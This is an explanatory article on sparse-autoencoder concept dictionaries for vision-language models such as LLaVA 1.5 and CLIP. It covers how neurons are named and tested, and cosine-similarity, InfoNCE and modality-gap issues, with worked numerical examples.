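# Cross-modal concept dictionaries: how neurons are linked to concepts shared by images and captions, and how the link is tested

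## Background: representations, sparse autoencoders and the dictionary they yield

A cross-modal concept dictionary lists the concepts that a vision-language model (a model that processes images and text) appears to use for both pictures and words. Each entry corresponds to one hidden unit of a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the model's internal vectors. The entry consists of the images and captions on which that unit takes its highest values.

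Concept 5478 is one entry in the dictionary that Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built in *VL-SAE* for LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The images that most activate unit 5478 are photographs and cartoons of people lying on a beach, and the paper reports that its top captions are close to the images in meaning. A person infers the label "lying on a beach" from these examples. The network was given no such label, and the number 5478 is only a position in a list of 32,768. The mix of photographs and cartoons suggests that the unit responds to the scene rather than to the visual style, though a handful of top examples is weak evidence for that.

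### Representations and the models that produce them

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector, and then into further vectors layer by layer. The vector by which a model encodes an image or a text at some layer is its representation of that input. In LLaVA 1.5 it has 4,096 numbers, and no single one of them need mean anything to a person. Much of the information lies in where the vector points, so the usual way to compare two representations is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

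cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) point in nearly the same direction, and their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Doubling the length of a vector does not change its cosine similarity to another vector.

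Contrastive models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, have one encoder for images and another for text. They are trained on many image-caption pairs to give each image a high cosine similarity with its own caption and a low one with the captions of other images. The trained model can measure how well a caption matches an image, but it cannot generate captions.

Generative models such as LLaVA produce text. A vision encoder (LLaVA uses CLIP's) turns the image into a series of vectors called image tokens, a connector converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model processes them together with the tokens of the user's question. Because the training task is to answer questions, training doesn't directly compare image vectors with caption vectors, and any agreement between the two is implicit. To get one vector per image and one per caption, Shen and colleagues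 average the image tokens and, separately, the text tokens at LLaVA's 29th layer.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation

A sparse autoencoder encodes a representation x as the activations of many neurons, with most activations equal to zero, and then approximately reconstructs x from them. "Neuron" here means a hidden unit of the autoencoder, which papers also call a latent or feature, not a unit of the vision-language model.

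The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds an offset b, which gives every neuron a raw score. A sparsity rule then silences most neurons. Under the rule called TopK, the k highest scores stay as they are and all others become zero:

h = TopK(Ex + b)

The decoder adds up the dictionary vectors of the active neurons, each multiplied by that neuron's activation:

x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ + c

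The dictionary vector dᵢ, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction that neuron i contributes to the reconstruction, and c is another offset. Training adjusts E, b, c and the dictionary vectors to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between a representation x and its reconstruction x̂, over a large set of representations. Shen and colleagues used 3 million image-caption pairs with no concept labels.

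An older recipe replaces TopK with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone, and adds a penalty on the total activation:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₙ|)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm, and λ sets its weight. L1 controls the number of active neurons only indirectly, through λ, whereas TopK sets the maximum directly. When Shen and colleagues compared the two, TopK gave dictionary entries whose images and captions agreed better, which they attribute to its tighter control over the number of active neurons.

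A toy example has five neurons and the representation x = (1.1, 1.6, 1.0). For simplicity, each neuron's encoder weights equal its dictionary vector, the offsets are zero, and k is 2.

| Neuron | Dictionary vector | Raw score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0) | −1.60 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.16 | 0 |

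TopK keeps neurons 3 and 4. The reconstruction is 1.00 × (0, 0, 1) + 1.94 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.164, 1.552, 1.0), and the squared error is 0.0064. With ReLU instead, neuron 5 would have stayed active at 0.16, changing the reconstruction to (1.164, 1.648, 0.872) and raising the error to about 0.023. The L1 sum would also have risen from 2.94 to 3.10, so on this input both terms of the loss push neuron 5's activation towards zero.

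Suppose x encodes a holiday picture, neuron 3's top-activating samples all show beaches, and neuron 4's all show people lying down. We can then read the code (0, 0, 1.00, 1.94, 0) as "beach, and lying down". These words are assigned after the code is computed, and they depend entirely on what someone saw in the samples.

### Why there are more neurons than dimensions

The dictionary for LLaVA has 32,768 neurons, eight for each of the representation's 4,096 dimensions, and only 256 neurons are active on any one input. It is this wide because models are conjectured to store more concepts than they have dimensions. In three dimensions at most three directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a model with five concepts to store has to let some directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this effect, which it calls superposition, in small networks, including some with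 five features and two dimensions. When each feature was rarely present, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. Overlap causes errors, such as the stray 0.16 on neuron 5 above, but they stay small as long as few concepts occur in the same input.

When several concepts overlap on one unit, the unit responds to unrelated things and is called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit in the original model that fires for both cellphones and rulers. A wide, sparse code has room to put cellphones on one neuron and rulers on another. A neuron that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemanticity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic units can arise even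 when a network has enough units for all its features. In the CLIP experiments of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, a sparse autoencoder no wider than the layer it described had more narrowly focused neurons than the layer itself, so sparsity helps separate concepts even without extra width.

A sparse autoencoder does not guarantee that each neuron represents a single concept, either. Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary one on LLaVA's images and captions together, and one of its entries combined "wire" with "summary tutorials".

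The opposite failure is a dead neuron, one that no input activates. In practice researchers have to pick a cut-off, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a neuron as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Under TopK, a neuron that never makes the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead neurons to reconstruct the part of x that the live neurons missed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that this removes almost all dead neurons by the end of training. The LLaVA dictionary has 15 dead neurons, which leaves 32,753 entries.

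### The assumption underneath

Sparse autoencoders assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a representation is approximately a sum of fixed directions, one per concept, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. Their decoder equation has this form, so they cannot serve as a neutral test of the hypothesis.

The evidence supports a modest version of the linear representation hypothesis. Linear classifiers can detect many concepts in a model's representations, and adding a single direction to the model's activations can change its behaviour predictably. However, Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

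Some of the counterexamples are smooth curves and surfaces, which Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by plotting a language model's representations of days, colours, ages and temperatures. The days of the week, for example, formed a cycle. When they moved a representation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve. A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct such a curve, but different neurons tend to respond to different stretches of it.

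*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that curves are not evidence against linear features. It recovers a curved arrangement using only the activations of twelve month-related neurons from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemini embeddings. The two papers disagree about whether the curve or the direction is basic. Either way, a dictionary entry may cover only part of a concept, and neighbouring entries may cover the rest.

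A cross-modal dictionary also requires that a picture of a beach and the word "beach" contribute to the same neuron. Support for this is newer because, according to *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to extend the linear hypothesis to multimodal representations.

### From labelled units to shared dictionaries

Researchers were naming single units before they used sparse autoencoders. They had already noticed a unit for table lamps in a network that classified places, and one for bicycle wheels in an object classifier, when Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search. Their program compared the image regions where a unit fired most strongly with regions that people had labelled, across 1,197 visual concepts. When they rotated the axes of one layer at random, which keeps all the information in place, the number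 of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Individual units in that network therefore matched concepts better than arbitrary directions did. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied units in CLIP and found one that responds to a spider, to the comic-book character Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". The word goes through the image encoder as a picture of text, so the finding does not yet link images with captions. According to OpenAI's account of the work, CLIP could often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They guessed that the information lay along a direction or in some more complex shape.

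Sparse autoencoders look for such directions. They grew out of 1990s work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied them to language models with billions of parameters. Early work on vision-language models dealt mostly with images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* decomposed CLIP's image representations and found neurons with a narrow focus, such as parrots. *SAVERA* (2026), a later method for connecting vision and language models, names among its predecessors PatchSAE, which analyses fine-grained visual concepts, and VISTA, which examines visual content through sparse features oriented towards text. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on four vision-language models and found that most concepts were active mainly for images or mainly for text. Shen and colleagues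 aimed to describe images and captions with one set of concepts, using a shared encoder.

### Why separate dictionaries do not line up

The neurons of a sparse autoencoder are numbered arbitrarily, so it wouldn't work to simply train one autoencoder on image representations and another on caption representations, then compare them neuron by neuron. In the toy case, swapping neurons 3 and 5, each with its encoder weights and dictionary vector, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The loss is the same for any order, so neuron 17 of the image dictionary has no relation to neuron 17 of the caption dictionary.

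Autoencoders from different training runs can differ in more than the order of their neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on language models, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then matched each neuron in one autoencoder to its best available partner in the other. They counted two neurons as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by dictionary vectors both paired them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of the neurons were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 neurons, 30% were. Many of the neurons that were not shared were still interpretable, so a single training run finds one workable set of concepts among several. The results depended more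 on the starting weights with TopK than with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

Later work makes this look less alarming. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the neurons that reappear from run to run carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction, while the unstable ones matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* similarly reports that the dictionaries for its four models vary, but a consistently recovered core accounts for nearly all of the reconstruction. So the entries that contribute most to reconstruction may well be reproducible, with two dictionaries differing mainly in the long tail of entries that contribute little.

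Separate image and caption dictionaries are less likely to match than Paulo and Belrose's pairs, because they differ in their training data as well as their starting weights. Shen and colleagues call the result concept mismatch, where the same position in the two dictionaries holds different concepts, and an image and its caption can activate unrelated positions. Using a single autoencoder for both removes the numbering problem, because images and captions then share one set of neurons. But a beach scene and the sentence describing it may still activate different neurons, since a shared dictionary can keep one neuron for pictures of beaches and another for the word "beach".

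## What it means for a neuron to stand for a concept

Someone who calls number 5478 the "lying on a beach" neuron could be making any of four claims:

- The neuron's top-activating images share a meaning.
- Its top-activating captions share that same meaning.
- It fires on both members of matched pairs, so a beach photograph and the photograph's own caption both activate it.
- Changing its activation changes the model's behaviour as the concept predicts, for example by making LLaVA mention a beach.

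The claims get stronger down the list, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

### From matching images to a change in behaviour

A neuron's top images can agree with each other while its top texts suggest a different concept. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose output is a long sparse vector, so they could inspect its units without an autoencoder. The top images of one unit show British currency, buildings and food, but the words that most activate it are mostly names of cities. Whether this counts as one concept, Britain, or two related ones depends on how strictly the reader defines a concept. The ordinary autoencoder's entry for "wire" and "summary tutorials" is a clearer mismatch.

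Even when the top images and top captions do agree, the neuron may not fire on both members of a pair, because researchers rank images and captions separately. Here is an invented neuron on four pairs:

| Image | Caption | Activation on image | Activation on caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbathers on a beach | "Finally, a day off" | 0.9 | 0 |
| An empty beach | "Our favourite place" | 0.8 | 0 |
| A hotel lobby | "Five minutes from the beach" | 0 | 0.9 |
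| A car park | "Parking for the beach" | 0 | 0.8 |

The neuron's top two images show beaches and its top two captions mention beaches, but no pair activates it with both its image and its caption. This happens because each caption describes something that its image doesn't show. A missing coactivation counts against a neuron only if the image and caption mean the same thing.

Coactivation is good evidence that a neuron stands for a concept only if the neuron is also quiet on pairs unrelated to that concept, because a neuron that fires on everything fires on both members of every pair. Shen and colleagues found that some of VL-SAE's neurons fire on almost every sample. One of these, with the top caption "hard rock artist performs", ranked among the strongest neurons for a picture of a kitchen. When they list the concepts in an input, they therefore divide each neuron's activation by its average,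 which removed the hard rock entry from the kitchen's list.

To test whether a neuron affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to change its activation and feed the decoded result back into the model. The sparse autoencoder only reads the model's representations, and the model runs without it, so a neuron could track beaches accurately in both modalities while the model's later layers make no use of that neuron's direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports such a test with a "pencil" neuron. Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote more and more about pencils as the researchers raised the neuron's activation. When Qin and colleagues strongly raised the activations of several units at once, however, the model often produced abnormally long, corrupted answers.

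The pencil neuron also shows that the four claims don't have to be established in order. It had the predicted effect on LLaVA's text, even though its autoencoder was image-only and so gave no evidence about captions.

### Where the concept comes from

All four claims take for granted that we know what the concept is. There are three common ways to specify it.

One way to define a concept is with labelled examples. A researcher collects images that show the concept and images that don't, then trains a linear classifier to separate their representations. The direction the classifier learns is called a concept activation vector, and projecting a new representation onto it gives a score for the concept. Because the researcher fixes the meaning of "beach" beforehand, they can discover that a neuron doesn't match it. However, every concept needs a new set of examples. Shen and colleagues add that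 hand-made concept sets often miss much of what the representations encode, and that it is hard to convert edited concept scores back into a representation.

Network Dissection (2017) searches for units that match labelled image regions. It needs labels for individual pixels, and *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) points out that it can only find concepts that its labelled dataset contains. It also set a fairly low threshold for a match, counting a unit as a detector if the overlap between its active regions and the labelled regions exceeded 4% of their combined area.

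Another way is to start from a fixed vocabulary. CLIP represents words and images in the same space, so the representation of the word "beach" can serve as the concept's vector. SpLiCE, a method from 2024, searches for a small set of words whose weighted vectors add up to roughly the representation of an image. It needs no labeled images, but it can't express a concept that its vocabulary lacks, and it relies on a shared space that LLaVA's hidden layers don't directly provide. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Discover-then-Name* that concept lists chosen in advance may also include concepts the model cannot detect, some of which aren't visual.

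Sparse autoencoders reverse the order. The neurons are learned first, and each neuron's concept is whatever its top-activating samples have in common. This needs no labels or word list, and training takes little compute. Shen and colleagues report training times of 132 to 446 seconds for three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on a single consumer graphics card. Most of the work comes afterwards, when someone has to interpret thousands of entries. Researchers also can't choose which concepts are learned, so the dictionary has no entry for "beach" if no neuron has learned it.

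Top-activating samples also depend on the pool they come from, and they can fail to reveal a unit's concept if the pool has no examples of it. Oikarinen and Weng showed this with the output units of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each output unit's correct concept is known because it is the name of the class. When they ran the classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small images that contains no birds, the top images for two heron units included dolphins and dinosaurs.

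I think there is a deeper problem, which is that this definition is partly circular.

If a neuron's top samples define the concept, the neuron necessarily matches the concept on those samples, so a mismatch can appear only on other inputs.

### How the neuron gets its name

The simplest way to name a set of samples is to rank the captions by activation and read the top ones. For the kitchen picture, VL-SAE's active entries included "toast popping out of a toaster" and "cans in a refrigerator in a restaurant". Captions like these are more specific than the concept is likely to be, and a person has to decide whether the first is about toast, toasters or breakfast. Qin and colleagues instead ran 98,619 single words through the text encoder and named each unit after the words that activated it most. Neither method can name a neuron that responds only to images.

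Rao and colleagues avoid that limitation by using the dictionary vector. They trained an autoencoder on CLIP's image representations alone, then encoded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder. Each neuron gets the word whose representation has the highest cosine similarity to its dictionary vector:

name of neuron i = the word v that maximises cos(dᵢ, T(v))

Here T(v) is the text representation of v. The reasoning is that the decoder contributes dᵢ when neuron i alone is active, so dᵢ should resemble the representation of an image that contains only the neuron's concept. CLIP's training places such an image close to a matching caption.

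In a user study, people judged whether each neuron's top images shared a meaning and whether its name fitted. Neurons whose dictionary vectors lay closer to their names had more consistent images. Some neurons with consistent images still had poor names, so a poor name does not prove that a neuron's images lack a shared meaning. Poor names are partly due to the vocabulary. Two neurons were both named "bridges" until more specific phrases were added to the vocabulary, which changed their names to "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". Removing "bridge" instead produced "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges.

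CLIP-Dissect compares the neuron with words across a set of images:

1. CLIP scores every image against every word in a vocabulary, which gives each word a list of scores.
2. The researcher records the neuron's activation on the same images.
3. The neuron gets the word whose scores best match its activations.

The result depends heavily on how the match is measured. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the vocabulary and the ImageNet validation images as the test set, cosine similarity between the two lists found the right name for 15.9% of the classifier's output units. The measure that Oikarinen and Weng prefer found it for 95.0%. It is a softened form of this score:

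score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

B is the set of images that most activate the neuron, and p(t | B) is CLIP's estimate of the probability that word t fits all of them. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises words that would fit almost any set of images. CLIP-Dissect could compare each word with the neuron's whole range of activations, but in practice the softened score uses only the top 100 images, so the method's best version describes only the top of that range. CLIP-Dissect needs only the neuron's activations, so it should also work for autoencoders trained on spaces that have no text representations.

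The remaining option is to give a language model the top samples, or descriptions of them, and ask for a phrase that covers them all. Oikarinen and Weng compared their method with MILAN, an earlier system that did something similar using a model trained on human descriptions of top-activating images. A phrase can express more than a single word, but MILAN's descriptions were often too generic, and one version described a bus unit as "vehicles". A summary is also limited to what the samples show. CLIP-Dissect identified the right species for 22 of 59 bird units using images without birds, but a summariser shown dolphins and dinosaurs would be unlikely to write "heron".

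All these procedures can return a name for a neuron that has no clear concept. CLIP-Dissect named one unit "music" when neither human annotators nor MILAN could explain it. Oikarinen and Weng suggest a minimum match score. In one network, 69.7% of the units they examined reached it, and in another, 77.8% did. Asking people whether a name fits is a rather lenient check. Crowd workers rated CLIP-Dissect's names 3.57 out of 5 on average, but they still rated randomly chosen names 2.61.

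### Hard cases

In one of Shen and colleagues' OpenCLIP examples, a picture of a motorcycle activates a "car" neuron. They attribute this to contrastive training, which compares images with captions but does not effectively model how images relate to one another, so images with different meanings can have similar representations. They did not test this explanation, and there are others. The neuron may stand for road vehicles in general and respond most strongly to cars. Checking its response to buses and lorries would help test this. Alternatively, TopK may be responsible, since poor matches fill the remaining places if fewer than 256 neurons suit the picture. Retraining with a smaller k would help test that explanation.

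Shen and colleagues observe that the captions in their examples do not activate the irrelevant neurons. Keeping only the neurons that both an image and its caption activate would therefore remove "car" from the motorcycle's list. This filter is useful, but it doesn't settle what the neuron stands for, because "car" is too narrow a name if motorcycles reliably activate the neuron.

A neuron's top samples can also agree on a concept when its moderate activations do not. Oikarinen and Weng took the most interpretable units in two image classifiers and sampled from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images. The units' names generally fitted the top 0.1%, but many images in the wider samples were only slightly related to them. Names for colours fitted the wider samples better. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because the ImageNet validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so even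 a perfect detector for one class would run out of correct images after the top 0.1%.

Only the inputs that activate a neuron matter here, but there are many. With 256 of 32,768 neurons active at a time, the average neuron in the LLaVA dictionary fires on one input in 128, or about 47,000 of the 6 million images and captions in the dataset. A handful of top samples gives little information about the rest. If the moderate activations come from deserts and harbours, "beach" describes only the neuron's high activations, and only samples from across the range of activations would show this.

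Captions can also leave out a concept that the images share. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit that fires on white backgrounds. They attribute CLIP-Dissect's failure to identify this concept to CLIP's difficulty in focusing on the background. A cross-modal dictionary has an additional problem, because people seldom mention a white background in a caption. Ranking the captions would still produce top captions, perhaps about shoes and kettles, and the neuron would get a name based on them. It would fail the tests that involve captions even if it tracked white backgrounds perfectly. Such a neuron stands for a visual concept, but the captions provide no evidence that the concept is cross-modal.

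A neuron can also be named after an object that captions mention rather than the feature it detects. CLIP-Dissect named one neuron "zebra" though it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" though it probably detects blue. The human annotators made the same mistake with the second neuron.

### Two meanings of "correlation"

Shen and colleagues write that each neuron "correlates" with a concept. This correlation is an association between the neuron's activity and the presence of the concept in an image or text input. They infer it from the samples that activate the neuron most. Quantifying it would require an independent label for whether each input contains the concept.

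The Pearson correlation between two neurons is something else. It measures how closely their activations rise and fall together, and it involves no concept at all:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two neurons' activations on item t, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Their Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Neurons for sand and sea could have a high correlation on holiday photographs even though they stand for different concepts.

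Two neurons can also stand for the same concept and be negatively correlated. For example, neuron A might have an activation of 1 on pictures of beaches and neuron B an activation of 1 on captions about beaches, with both at zero on everything else. The data are four image-caption pairs, two about beaches and two about cities. If we treat the four images and four captions as eight separate inputs, A and B are never active together, and their correlation r is −0.33. If we instead compare A's activation on each image with B's activation on the matching caption, the two lists are identical, and r is 1. The correlation therefore depends on whether we count each input or each pair as one item, and we can't tell from either value that the shared concept is "beach".

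Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, make a related distinction between two scores. The BridgeScore, from *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*, reflects how often two neurons are jointly active across matched samples. Their own score measures how similar the images that activate a single neuron are to the texts that activate it. Those images and texts needn't come from the same pairs, so the invented beach neuron in the table above could score well without ever firing on both members of a pair.

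## Measuring whether an image and a caption mean the same

Reconstruction loss never compares an image with a caption, so it doesn't specifically encourage a shared autoencoder to use the same neuron for both. To encourage shared neurons, researchers need a measure that is high when an image and a text mean the same thing and low when they don't. Shen and colleagues use cosine similarity. Their encoder activates neurons according to distance, so an image and a caption with high cosine similarity get similar activations. If cosine similarity doesn't reflect meaning well, the dictionary will have errors too.

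### Why cosine similarity suits CLIP better than LLaVA

Since contrastive training already ties cosine similarity to matching, Shen and colleagues use the outputs of OpenCLIP's two encoders as they are.

LLaVA's training includes no such comparison, but its images and text still align to some degree. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) found that image and text tokens became more similar during training in a system built on the language model Vicuna. It also found that their similarity rose through the layers of that system and of LLaVA 1.5. But we can't tell from a rise in average similarity which caption belongs to which image.

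Raw cosine values inside generative models can be misleading. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3's representations of the words "apple" and "orange" with its representations of 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were more similar to the noise than to the fruit. A second model, InternVL 3, had no such anomaly in its middle layers. In Gemma 3's earlier and later layers, the values still fluctuated, but each word was reliably more similar to its own fruit than to the other one. Comparing a word's similarity to a right and a wrong image can therefore be informative even when a single cosine value is not.

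Generative models process image and text tokens with the same weights, which can make the tokens look alike whatever they contain. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the image tokens entering 13 models with random noise of the same magnitude. Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four standard similarity scores did not reliably fall. One of these, the cosine between the best-matching directions among the image tokens and the text tokens, had a median of 0.705 with the right image and 0.830 with noise. Wang and colleagues attribute the high similarity mainly to a matrix in each layer that pushes all tokens towards the same few directions. They did not test LLaVA 1.5, and their scores compare sets of tokens rather than averaged vectors, but the same mechanism could inflate LLaVA's raw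 cosine similarities.

### The auxiliary autoencoder

For generative models, Shen and colleagues add a step before the sparse autoencoder. They train a separate, non-sparse network, called the auxiliary autoencoder, to convert LLaVA's vectors into new vectors whose cosine similarity does track shared meaning.

The module's inputs are the averaged image tokens, xᵥ, and the averaged text tokens, xₜ. Averaging discards token order, but this may not matter much for images. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the image tokens within each picture, median accuracy dropped by only 0.8 points. Averaging is more of a concern when an object is small. If a dog takes up 20 of 500 image tokens, those tokens contribute 4% of the average, although earlier layers may have spread information about the dog to other tokens.

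For Qwen-VL, another generative model, the vectors come from layer 26, compared with layer 29 for LLaVA. Shen and colleagues chose late layers because the concepts there tend to be easier to interpret. In Qwen-VL, they stopped just before layer 27, where image and text representations begin to converge, because they feared that the convergence might lose distinct visual information. Late layers also avoid a problem that *LatentLens* (2026) describes. In early layers, image tokens tend to be closer to text representations from later layers than to those from their own layer, so comparing image and text within an early layer would understate their agreement.

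Each modality then has its own encoder and its own decoder, all of them single linear layers:

zᵥ = Eᵥ(xᵥ), x̂ᵥ = Dᵥ(zᵥ)

zₜ = Eₜ(xₜ), x̂ₜ = Dₜ(zₜ)

The intermediate vectors zᵥ and zₜ have as many dimensions as the originals, and they are what the sparse autoencoder later receives. The training loss has three terms:

loss = InfoNCE(zᵥ, zₜ) + ‖x̂ᵥ − xᵥ‖² + ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖²

The InfoNCE term is a contrastive loss of the kind used to train CLIP, computed here on the intermediate vectors. The other two terms penalise the module for losing information about the original vectors. Shen and colleagues trained the module for 50 epochs in batches of 2,048 pairs, then trained the sparse autoencoder on the module's intermediate vectors for 10 epochs.

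InfoNCE treats matching as a multiple-choice question. Given an image, which caption in the batch belongs to it? Each cosine similarity is divided by a temperature, here 0.07, and exponentiated, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true caption's share of the total:

loss for one image = −log [exp(cos(true)/0.07) / Σ exp(cos(each caption)/0.07)]

Take a batch of three captions, one true and two wrong:

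| Caption | Cosine similarity | Divided by 0.07 | Exponential | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.30 | 4.29 | 72.7 | 0.771 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 2.86 | 17.4 | 0.185 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 0.044 |

The loss is −log 0.771, or about 0.26. The low temperature magnifies small differences. At a temperature of 1, the true caption's share would be only 0.367 and the loss about 1.00. The full InfoNCE loss also matches each caption against the images in the batch.

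This calculation includes the true caption in the denominator, as *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) does in its contrastive loss. The formula in Shen and colleagues' appendix sums over only the wrong captions, which would give −1.21 here. Both versions give a lower loss when the true caption scores higher than the others.

The InfoNCE loss depends only on the differences between the cosines, so values of 0.10, 0 and −0.10 would give exactly the same loss as the values in the table. This makes InfoNCE resistant to the effect that Wang and colleagues found, because a similarity that all images share with all captions doesn't help match an image to its caption.

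### How much the step contributes

Shen and colleagues tested the module by removing it from the full LLaVA system and training VL-SAE on the original vectors. They report within-neuron similarity, which compares a neuron's top images with its own top captions, and between-neuron similarity, which compares those images with other neurons' top captions. A good dictionary has high within-neuron similarity and low between-neuron similarity.

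| System for LLaVA 1.5 | Within-neuron | Between-neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.2086 | 0.1902 | 0.0184 |
| Standard, with the auxiliary autoencoder | 0.2092 | 0.1908 | 0.0184 |
| Full VL-SAE | 0.2257 | 0.1828 | 0.0429 |
| Full VL-SAE, without the auxiliary autoencoder | 0.2084 | 0.2034 | 0.0050 |

Without the module, a neuron's top images are barely closer to its own captions than to those of other neurons, and the system does worse than the standard one. The module does almost nothing for a standard autoencoder. It is useful because it makes cosine similarity meaningful for an encoder that relies on that measure. Shen and colleagues warn that scores can differ only slightly even between matching and non-matching pairs, so a small absolute change isn't necessarily a small improvement. They give no error margins for these figures.

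### Captions as a stand-in for meaning

The loss uses pairing as a proxy for meaning. It treats an image and a caption as meaning the same thing if someone published them together and as meaning different things if they come from different pairs, but both assumptions are often false.

Captions omit much of what their images show, but the mathematical model in *Same Concept, Different Directions* explicitly assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions tend to name the most salient objects. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) calls this an information imbalance and notes that even a perfect image encoder could hardly predict which details a caption will mention. For the neuron that detects white backgrounds, captions give InfoNCE almost nothing to match. Without the reconstruction terms, the image encoder could discard the background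 altogether.

Other captions in the batch may also fit the image. Suppose the caption at 0.20 in the example is a good description too, and the module correctly raises it to 0.30. The loss then rises from 0.26 to 0.72. Researchers call such captions false negatives, and they are extremely common in some fields. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) counted them in batches of chest X-rays. In a batch of 1,024, "no lung opacity" was true of about 686 images other than its own, or 67%. For "fracture", a rare finding, the figure was about 17, or 1.7%. Web captions are more varied than short medical statements, so these rates don't transfer to the data Shen and colleagues used. But with 2,048 pairs in a batch, even a 1% rate would give each image about 20 false negatives.

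Two papers offer partial remedies. *Learning from Failures* (2026) uses classification datasets, one of which has only two categories. It merges several of them before drawing batches, so that fewer examples in a batch have the same meaning. *RzenEmbed* (2025) drops a wrong answer from the denominator if it is too similar to the right one. This requires an existing measure of similarity, although comparing two captions is easier than comparing a caption with an image.

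The wrong captions can also be too easy to reject. A model can use the general scene alone to tell that "a chef in a kitchen" doesn't describe a beach photograph, without noticing whether anyone is lying down. *FineGen* (2026) points out that ordinary batches therefore put little pressure on a model to learn local details. One response is to add nearly correct captions, for example by changing a colour, but altering words without looking at the image can create new false negatives, because a picture of "a happy dog" may also show "a playful dog". *FineGen* checks each altered caption against the image before using it.

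Together, these problems limit how fine a difference cosine similarity can detect. A module trained this way may distinguish beaches from kitchens very well but be unreliable on posture, colour or background.

### The modality gap

In CLIP and similar models, images and captions occupy separate regions of the shared space. This separation is the modality gap, and it lowers the cosine similarity even of pairs that match perfectly. In a toy version, the first two numbers encode content and the third encodes only the modality:

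- beach photograph: (1, 0, 1)
- beach caption: (1, 0, −1)
- city photograph: (0, 1, 1)
- city caption: (0, 1, −1)

The beach photograph has a cosine similarity of 0 with its own caption, −0.5 with the city caption and 0.5 with the city photograph. It is therefore more similar to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption. Its own caption still ranks above the city caption, and InfoNCE measures only that ranking, so contrastive training can leave a gap between images and captions.

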